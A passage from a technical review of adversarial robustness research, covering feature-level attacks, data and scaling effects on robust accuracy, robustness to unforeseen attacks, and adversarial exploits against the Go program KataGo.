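An earlier experiment used 100 steps of PGD against a single hidden classifier and ignored the network's own output. This broke defences that had held up against ordinary PGD. In those networks, the loss at the output was nearly flat around each image, but small changes to the pixels could still alter the hidden features enough to cause wrong answers. The network that restricts its hidden space was most vulnerable six blocks from the end. Its training objective rewarded well-separated later features, so these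 could look well separated even though an attacker could still corrupt the earlier features they were computed from.

LAFEAT improves only slightly on AutoAttack against networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, which is mildly reassuring. If these networks also had fragile hidden features behind a flat loss, LAFEAT should have found many more errors.

These results might suggest including the hidden layers in the training attack. Yu and colleagues tried this by adding classifiers to the hidden blocks and training them adversarially along with the output, still with seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy under LAFEAT rose from 41.05% to 41.26%. They call this an improvement, but they trained only one network of each kind, and repeated runs of the same method can easily differ by that much. The rise in clean accuracy, from 79.56% to 83.53%, is more interesting.

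A related method fine-tunes an adversarially trained network against perturbations of its hidden layers. It scores 49.12% on RobustBench, five points above the network of Mądry and colleagues but four below TRADES. All three use the same architecture. Attacking features during training can therefore improve a basic form of adversarial training, but so far it hasn't beaten a better loss applied at the output.

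### Geometry as a measure of robustness

If a network's robustness lies in its representation, it might be possible to measure it by how far an attack moves that representation, instead of by counting wrong answers. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 48 small networks that classify MNIST digits. They trained three without attacks and each of the other 45 against one of three single-step attacks at one of five radii.

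The three attacks follow the same gradient but scale it differently. The sign attack (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε. The Euclidean attack scales the gradient to a fixed length. The peak attack, labeled ℓ∞ in the paper, scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε, and the other pixels move less. The sign and peak attacks both keep each pixel's change within ε, but the sign attack's perturbations are much larger overall. At ε = 8/255, they had an average length of 0.67, against 0.16 for the peak attack.

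Their main geometric measure is normalized displacement:

average distance between each image's clean and attacked representations ÷ median distance between two clean representations

They also mapped the representations into three dimensions with a method that links each clean image to its attacked copy. They then counted how often an image's clean representation was among the ten clean ones nearest to its attacked representation.

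The peak-trained networks looked the most robust when each network was tested against its own training attack, which is the usual practice. At 16/255 they lost 8.9 points of accuracy, while the sign-trained networks lost 18.6 and the Euclidean-trained ones 22.0. But the peak-trained networks ranked last on geometry. Their representations moved the most, by 0.153 on average over the three attacks, and only 55% of attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways.

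Their own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the networks took tests of different difficulty. When all of them face the same attack, accuracy also puts the peak-trained networks last among the defended ones. These are the accuracies at 16/255 (for the Euclidean attack, a length of 1):

| Trained against | Sign attack | Euclidean attack | Peak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
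| Sign attack | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| Euclidean attack | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| Peak attack | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

The same holds at 8/255 and 32/255. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with the same ε aren't necessarily equally hard. They present geometry as a way around this problem, but testing every network against every attack solves it using only accuracy.

Displacement, the geometric measure, adds some information that accuracy doesn't capture. Under the sign attack at 32/255, undefended networks lost 85.6 points of accuracy, peak-trained networks 72.1 and sign-trained networks 32.6. The corresponding displacements were 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206. Peak training thus gave roughly a quarter of the accuracy benefit of sign training, but more than half of the reduction in displacement. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so it doesn't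 reflect training that makes an attack less damaging without defeating it. However, displacement also includes movement in directions that don't affect the answer.

The networks had only two hidden layers and learned from 1,000 images, so the numbers may not hold for larger networks. The single-step attacks are a more serious limitation. If a network masks its gradients, a weak attack produces a harmless perturbation that may barely move the representation, so the network scores well on both measures. Detecting this would require searching for the allowed change that moves the representation furthest, and the result would again be only as reliable as the search.

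## More data, larger models and longer training

Changes aimed directly at a network's features have added at most a few points of robust accuracy. The larger gains on CIFAR-10 came from more images, larger networks and longer training. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which still ranked first in April 2026. Over that time, the number of steps in the leading methods' training attack rose only from seven to ten, so a stronger attack can't explain most of the rise in accuracy.

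The leaderboard also shows roughly how much the extra images contributed. The best entry trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images scores 58.09%, so about 14 of the 30 points came from better use of the same images. The other 16 came from methods that added images, although many of these also used larger networks and trained for longer.

### Why robustness takes more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD. The network resisted the attack on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. A stronger training attack would not obviously help this robustness carry over to new images.

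They then asked how many examples it takes to train a robust classifier. In their main model, an input has d coordinates, and the two classes are normally distributed around opposite means of length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a small constant times the fourth root of d. A single labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. To get robust error that low, a learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack.

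A numerical example shows why robust classification can take more training examples than ordinary classification. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The simplest way to learn from one example is to multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights, so each weight is 1 plus noise. The clean margin on a new input is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the noise makes many of the weights large, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can therefore reduce the margin by about 20,350, to about −10,350.

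If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1, and the absolute weights add up to about 11,700. The attacker can remove only 5,850, which leaves a margin of about 4,150. Both classifiers use the same 10,000 coordinates, and the additional examples only made the weights more accurate.

In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand attack. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example for any ε below 1, because the rounding undoes every allowed change. This robustness is real, unlike that of the rounding defence described earlier, because the two possible values are so far apart. Here a better feature removes the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly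 reduced the number of images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Robust overfitting

If images are the limit, training for longer on the same ones should eventually stop helping. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does harm. This is the robust overfitting mentioned earlier. It began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

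| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping at the right moment is therefore worth eight points on CIFAR-10, with no change to the attack, the data or the network. It also accounts for much of the early progress in the field. The 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it reached only 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping scored 57.7% under the same attack. (With stronger tests and the same stopping rule for both, TRADES regained a lead of about one point, as described above.)

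Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting on an 18-layer network. Early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Without it, a penalty on large weights gave at most 47.0%, mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) gave 50.9% and cutout (blanking a random patch of each image) gave 51.2%. Only more images clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images and stopping early raised robust accuracy to 59.8%. They chose that checkpoint using the test set, which slightly inflates the result, but the same choice without the extra images gave only 53.3%.

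Larger networks also overfitted, but their best and final accuracies were both higher. It is odd that a larger network helps while a longer run hurts, since both let the model fit its training images more closely. Rice and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

### Unlabelled photographs

The 500,000 images came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Carmon and colleagues searched a collection of 80 million small web images for ones that resemble CIFAR-10. Because the images had no usable labels, they labeled them with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then used both sets for adversarial training. The resulting network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, which used a slightly deeper network and no added images.

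Carmon and colleagues also trained on the same photographs without an attack. Clean accuracy was 96.4%, but robust accuracy was zero, so the photographs improve adversarial training but can't replace it. Correct labels matter less, since replacing most of SVHN's true labels with a classifier's predictions did little harm.

Gowal and colleagues used these photographs as the extra images in their attack-step experiment, where the added data improved ten-step training by 7.6 points. They also collected new sets in the same way, by taking the images that a classifier scored most confidently. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They conclude that the last increase did harm because the additional images were less like CIFAR-10. But the drop is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it is safer to say that the second half-million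 images brought no gain.

### Synthetic images

Image generators removed this limit on supply. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, can produce as many CIFAR-10-like images as anyone wants. RobustBench has entries for two sizes of the same kind of network trained with different added images:

| Added images | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
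|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic (2023) | 67.31% | not listed |
| 50 million synthetic (2023) | not listed | 70.69% |

The 2023 entries are from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The smaller network scored four points higher with 20 million images from the paper's newer generator than with 100 million from an older one. This suggests that quality matters at least as much as quantity, although other training details also differ between rows. Added images can also make up for a small network. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50%, slightly more than the best entry of any size without added images.

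Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ran a cleaner test. They trained the same transformer for the same time against the same ten-step attack, and varied only the share of synthetic images in each batch:

| Share of synthetic images | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 71.29% |
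| 90% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 73.56% |

The gain of 17 points is far larger than any produced by strengthening an already adequate attack. Part of it probably comes from reducing robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping, and 50,000 real images are far too few for such a long run. With enough synthetic images, the real ones were almost unnecessary. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with a network trained without real images.

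### Network size and weight averaging

Larger networks help less than more images do. With no added images, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.91% by increasing the network from 36 million to 186 million parameters. The network's shape also matters. A network with 46 layers had robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than a wider one with 28 layers that took the same time to train, though the advantage shrank to 0.66 points with added photographs.

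Larger models seem to help more when there are more training images. Increasing the model from 36 million to 267 million parameters gained 3.1 points with added photographs and the full recipe. Without the photographs, an increase from 186 million to 267 million gained only 0.3 points, although that is also a much smaller increase in size.

Weight averaging needs only a second copy of the weights, which the program updates after each training step:

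θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the current weights and θ′ is their running average, which is used at test time. With τ = 0.995, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps and smooths out the random movement of the weights from batch to batch. Its robust accuracy stays near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping is less likely to miss it.

The gain from averaging, which Gowal and colleagues measured at 1.41 points without added photographs, fell to 0.73 points with them. Averaging and added photographs probably reduce the same overfitting, which would explain the smaller gain.

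### A scaling law for robust accuracy

By 2023, the best networks used more images, more parameters and more training at once, and nobody knew which combination gave the most robustness for a given amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the training runs described earlier, which varied the network's size and the number and quality of the synthetic images. In slightly simplified notation, it is

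loss = A / Nᵖ + B(1 + F)ᵇ / D^q + E(1 + F)ᵉ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how far the statistics of the synthetic images are from those of real ones. It ranged from 1.65 for the best images to 35.54 for the worst, and zero would be a perfect match. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. (The loss is the TRADES loss.)

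A larger network reduces only the first term, more images reduce only the second, and neither reduces the third. Worse images raise the second and third terms, so no number of poor images can replace good ones. The formula predicted the losses for two sets of images not used to fit it, but it fitted badly when Bartoldson and colleagues included the very worst images, which required a more complicated formula.

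The fit implies that, with good images, the numbers of parameters and images should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation should go into a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. By this standard, earlier leading networks were too large for the data they used. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network with the same computation as the 267-million-parameter network that had reached 70.69%, and the smaller network reached 71.59%.

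Their best network has 94 layers and reached 73.71%. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million synthetic images and the real training set. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching human accuracy, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the study's best network used. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

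An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude needs caution. The two formulas give nearly the same lowest possible loss for images of the quality available (0.56 and 0.55 for one good generator), but for perfect images one gives 0.48 and the other 0.52. Both also describe only one type of network, one loss function and one training attack, and a better training recipe could have a different limit.

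#### A more pessimistic law, and why it failed

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had reached a bleaker result in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best accuracy under AutoAttack grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 64% to only 65.5%, and reaching 74% would take more than a million times the computation.

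Bartoldson and colleagues came close to 74% with perhaps 20 to 30 times the computation of the largest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues, by a rough count from the published settings. The main difference is probably the number of images. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so their additional computation went into larger networks, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same data. Their law is a fair description of what more computation achieves when the number of images is limited.

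They also trained a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from six choices: the number of parameters, the loss, the activation function, weight averaging, synthetic images and the number of attack steps (from one to ten). The three most useful predictors were synthetic images, the loss and the number of parameters. The number of attack steps was not among them, even though the range included single-step training. Such rankings depend on which values the experimenters tried, so this is only weak evidence against the attack explanation, but it agrees with the controlled experiments.

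### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A limit of 90% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images have no correct label. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions.

The three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Assuming they would also recognize all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31% under the same assumption.

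The human error of nearly 10% is higher than the share of images the attack spoiled. About a third of those errors would have happened without an attack, because people also misread some of the tiny clean pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence or at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In some, the original object had become unrecognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, so the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

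The human estimate closely matches the predicted plateau, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The estimate comes from only three people in one laboratory. The images were also designed to fool one network, and attacking a more robust network might produce images that look even more convincingly like the wrong class.

The finding also matters for the attack explanation, because adversarial training assumes that every allowed change leaves the correct label unchanged. If a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into something people see as another animal, training on that image teaches the network a wrong label. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that training attacks produce such images as well. As networks become more robust, the most damaging allowed change is more likely to alter what the picture shows, so training on attacks closer to the worst case may at some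 point become harmful.

### Transformers and ImageNet

Wide convolutional networks held the top places on CIFAR-10 for years, while transformers led the ImageNet rankings. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers simply needed more images than CIFAR-10 provides. They used the 50 million synthetic images from the 2023 work and got these results under AutoAttack:

| Network | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
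|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling the smaller transformer's training time helped slightly more than switching to the larger transformer. There was no sign of the harm Rice and colleagues found in long runs, even though 10,000 epochs must have repeated each synthetic image several times. The transformers needed a newer optimizer, Lion, because the standard one failed to train them. Lion alone doesn't explain the gain, since it raised a convolutional network's robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

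The last result is 1.3 points above the top RobustBench entry. RobustBench doesn't list it, so the figure comes from the team's own run of AutoAttack. New entries to the leaderboard have slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at this radius, none published after 2024.

Robust accuracy is much lower on ImageNet, even at half the radius. The 30 networks that Bunzel collected average 46.69% at 4/255. Their clean accuracy averages 73.12%, about 8.5 points below the same architectures with ordinary training. The ten most robust average 77.94% on clean images. The comparable drop on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points, so the loss of clean accuracy is no smaller with ImageNet's larger and more varied training set.

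### Better features or better estimates

All these gains came with an almost unchanged training attack, but better features are not the only possible explanation. More data can also help a network weight the same features more accurately, as in the example with 10,000 noisy coordinates. Statisticians call this a reduction in estimation error.

Synthetic images count against the simplest version of that account. The generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, and RobustBench lists the networks trained on their output as using no extra data. In the noisy-coordinate example, such a generator would be useless. It could estimate the class mean from one example and produce a million new inputs, but their average would be the same noisy estimate. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to any learning algorithm, including a generator combined with a classifier, so adding a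 generator can't get around it. Yet on CIFAR-10, synthetic images took the same architecture from 57% to 71%. The original 50,000 images must therefore have contained more useful information than adversarial training was extracting from them. The generator may help by supplying variations that a network can't memorize, but that doesn't explain what the network learns from them.

One experiment that could separate the explanations would train one network on the original 50,000 images and another on a larger set, then retrain each network's decision layer on the other's images. If the network first trained on more images stays just as robust, the gain comes from its representation. If the network first trained on fewer images catches up, the gain comes from better estimates in the decision layer. Shafahi and colleagues' work on frozen features makes the first outcome more likely, but they did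 not vary the amount of data.

The other experiment deals with noise inside the representation itself. In that model, averaging 25 classifiers, each trained on one example, gives exactly the classifier learned from all 25, so averaging weak learners provides the full benefit of more data. One could train many networks on separate small sets of images and average their outputs. If the average matched a single network trained on all the images, estimation error would explain most of the gain. If it fell well short, the single network had probably learned something from the larger dataset that could not be learned from any of the smaller ones.

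Gowal, Debenedetti, Bartoldson and their colleagues compared accuracies and losses, which can't show whether robustness comes from stronger training attacks or better learned features. Prach and Lampert (2024) come closer to an answer in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They used networks built so that the output can never change by more than the input does, measured in Euclidean distance, which certifies robustness without any training attack. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images added about five points of certified accuracy, with total computation held constant. The benefit of data therefore doesn't depend on adversarial training, and gradient masking can't have inflated it. The networks could also fit their training images robustly, so their size wasn't what limited them.

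Prach and Lampert then split the images into directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 of 3,072 directions hold 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only those classified 43% of test images correctly. Removing the first 512 directions left 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still reached about 85%. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals. When they kept only the first 16 directions and everything after the 512th, ordinary training reached 86% and robust training 35%.

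Networks generalize poorly from the strong signals in CIFAR-10 and well from the weak ones, but the weak ones can't support robustness. This fits the idea that robust features exist but take more images to learn, in which case better features and better estimates are partly the same thing. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns fixed directions in pixel space, a small Euclidean radius and an unusual kind of network. Repeating the test on networks adversarially trained on 50,000 and on 50 million images would show whether the larger dataset changes which signals they use.

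## Attacks of a kind not used in training

More images, larger networks and longer training have greatly raised robust accuracy, but nearly always against the kind of change used in training. An attacker could instead warp an image, pixelate it or cover it with artificial snow. The better attacks described earlier, such as AutoAttack, search more thoroughly among the same allowed changes. Even a perfect training attack doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, because the inner maximum covers only the allowed set S.

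The linear example shows how badly this can go. Suppose a second attacker may change the coordinates by any amounts, as long as the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most 1.05. The worst-case margin is then y(w·x) − 1.05‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. The strong coordinate keeps a weight of 1, and the 100 weak coordinates share the weight in the first column:

| Weight of each weak coordinate | Clean margin | Margin if each coordinate can shift by 0.2 | Margin under the Euclidean attack |
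|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.31 | 4.1 | −2.3 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 11.0 | −9.2 | 0.45 |

Exact adversarial training against the first attacker gives all but one coordinate a weight of 0. The resulting classifier fails against the Euclidean attacker, who can concentrate the whole change on the one coordinate still in use. The undefended classifier, whose weights are all 1, withstands this attacker. Exact training against the Euclidean attacker gives those same coordinates weights of about 0.31, and that classifier fails against the first attacker. A weight of 0.05 resists both attacks, but training on either one alone wouldn't find it. Searching more thoroughly for attacks during training wouldn't help, since both searches are already exact.

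### Training at one norm and testing at others

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues measured this effect in deep networks. They trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack, mostly using ten-step attacks, and tested them with 200-step attacks. The main experiments used ResNet-50 networks and 100 classes of ImageNet.

Their score for a network against one attack adds up its accuracy at six sizes of change. It then divides by the total of the best accuracies that training on that same attack achieved, and multiplies by 100. A score of 100 therefore means that a network does as well as networks trained for the attack. The "unforeseen" score averages six attacks: elastic warping, fog, snow, a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise, changes to the JPEG encoding, and changes with a limit on the sum of all pixel shifts. Euclidean lengths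 are for pixel values from 0 to 255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Score, per-pixel attack | Score, Euclidean attack | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| Per-pixel, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
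| Euclidean, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| Euclidean, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness does carry over to other attacks, but incompletely. Training on per-pixel changes at 8/255 triples the unforeseen score, yet leaves it less than halfway to what training on each attack would give. Raising the radius from 8/255 to 32/255 adds 5.5 points against the per-pixel attack and costs ten points against unforeseen attacks and thirty against the Euclidean one. Someone who tested only with per-pixel changes would think the network had improved. (The small increases in radius on CIFAR-10 described earlier had much milder effects, but that test used the same kind of attack as the training.)

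Training on Euclidean attacks transfers better to per-pixel attacks than the reverse. A model trained on Euclidean attacks of length 2,400 scores 79.6 against per-pixel attacks, while one trained on per-pixel attacks of size 16/255 scores 60.0 against Euclidean attacks.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the 2019 paper under the same title and added a test on all of ImageNet. The test averages a network's accuracy under eight attacks, including a wood-grain overlay, colored polygons and pixelation. Euclidean training again did better, giving a ResNet-50 an average accuracy of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for per-pixel training and 1.6% for ordinary training.

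However, that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the Euclidean-trained network scores 39.7% and the per-pixel-trained network 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. JPEG encoding transforms small patches of the image while roughly preserving Euclidean length, so the JPEG attack may be closer to the Euclidean one. The later results therefore give little reason to think that Euclidean training produces generally better features.

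### Whether learned features carry over

If a network relies on the same features as people do, it should resist a wide range of changes that leave the picture recognizable, including ones nobody trained it on. Kaufmann and colleagues tested many networks that had never seen an attack:

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Per-pixel attack, 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
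|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Euclidean | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base | Per-pixel, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, has no robustness to the per-pixel attack but does better on unforeseen attacks than an adversarially trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, does best of all. Size explains only part of these results. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from its predecessor mainly in label-free pre-training and a new normalization layer, and at 198 million parameters those changes raised the average from 10.6% to 19.1%. Better representations can evidently bring some robustness without adversarial training.

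That robustness is uneven, though. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 39.1% under elastic warping but 0.0% under the JPEG attack, so an attacker who can choose the method can always succeed. The DINOv2 result also needs checking, because undefended networks normally score zero under the per-pixel attack, and the paper gives DINOv2 15.3% in one table and 27.7% in another. The tests all use gradients, so partial gradient masking is possible.

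Experiments that keep the training attack and change something else provide better evidence. PixMix, a form of data augmentation, mixes training images with other pictures. When Kaufmann and colleagues added it to TRADES on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1% at a radius of 4/255 and from 41.4% to 47.4% at 8/255. PixMix alone reached only 15.0%, so it could not replace the training attack.

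Synthetic images probably help too. A network trained at radius 4/255 on 50 million of them reached 51.5%, compared with 41.5% for one trained at 8/255 on the original images. The smaller radius is unlikely to explain the gain, because it gave the lower score in the PixMix experiment.

Training that acts directly on features has also improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. Perceptual adversarial training limits how far an attack can move the hidden activations of an image classifier, a distance that estimates how different the image looks to people. On a hundred ImageNet classes, it scored 26.2% under unforeseen attacks, against 22.6% for the best network trained with an ordinary limit. Adding variational regularization, a penalty on variation in the high-level features, raised the score to 29.5%. Changing the set of allowed attacks thus helped about as much as constraining the features.

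Methods that use no training attack improve robustness to unforeseen attacks less than adversarial training does. In the 2019 experiments, AugMix, which combines simple random alterations of each image, raised a ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. Pre-training on about a billion photographs raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. Euclidean adversarial training reached 50.7, although it used fewer training images and had much lower accuracy on unaltered images.

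For someone who has to defend a system, the result against the worst attack matters more than the average. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths each. It found that average performance had improved, but every network did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. How alarming this is depends on the largest strengths tested, since a big enough change defeats any network. The gap between average and worst case is also large in other tests. Talluri's review reports a gap of 23.5 points for leading CIFAR-10 networks, measured with the tool it presents.

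### Training on several attacks at once

Adding a second kind of attack to training helped little or not at all in experiments by Kang and colleagues. They computed both a per-pixel and a Euclidean attack on every image and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. This doubled the computation and raised the best score on unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. Pairing the per-pixel attack with one that limits the sum of pixel shifts did worse than training on that second attack alone. Pairing the per-pixel attack with elastic warping never matched training on moderate warping alone.

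Joint training on the per-pixel and Euclidean attacks may have failed because it was nearly the same as training on the Euclidean attack alone. At every Euclidean radius, the jointly trained network scores within about a point of the network trained only on the Euclidean attack, even against the per-pixel attack. The Euclidean attack probably gave the higher loss most of the time, so the per-pixel attack added computation but had little effect on the weights. In the linear example, joint training would help because each attack rules out the solution that training on the other alone would favor. It would also reduce the margin under the first attack from 0.80 to about 0.30.

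Kaufmann and colleagues report a more encouraging result for a method that learns to generate noise for several norms at once. It scored 51.1% under unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, against 21.4% for the best network trained on a single norm. But elsewhere in the paper, a single-norm network with apparently the same architecture scored 45.8% on this benchmark. If that is the right comparison, the gain is about five points instead of thirty.

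An alternative is to add attacks to training one at a time as they appear. Talluri's review describes continual robust training, in which Dai and colleagues (2025) penalized changes in the logits to help a network stay robust to earlier attacks. They tested the method on more than a hundred combinations of attacks. The method avoids retraining against every attack each time a new one is added, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to a kind of attack that training hasn't yet included.

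### Superhuman Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies the board game Go for three reasons. An attacker can play any legal move and nothing else, whereas nobody can list every change to an image that leaves its content intact. Victory is unambiguous. Playing well against strong opponents also doesn't conflict with resisting attacks.

The target was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. It combines a convolutional network, trained by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move, and KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits or more. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures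 it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late, whereas an amateur would capture the small group first. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

An adversary in these experiments is a small network that learns by playing thousands of games against a fixed copy of the victim. It can query the victim's network but can't see its weights. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one:

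| Victim | Adversary's strategy | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's training computation, relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
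| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, tenth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, tenth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same | Ring, another separately trained | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The tenth-round adversary is the one trained against the finished defence. The computation includes that of any adversary from which training started.)

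#### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer began the first defence by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions that the original adversary tends to reach. The program soon stopped losing to that adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that used a slightly different ring.

Another attack, the gift attack, uses no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. After the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Another new ring adversary then won 75% of games after 293 GPU-days of further training, compared with the more than 41,000 GPU-days used to train the victim.

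#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence automated this process. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, and it usually beat earlier adversaries too.

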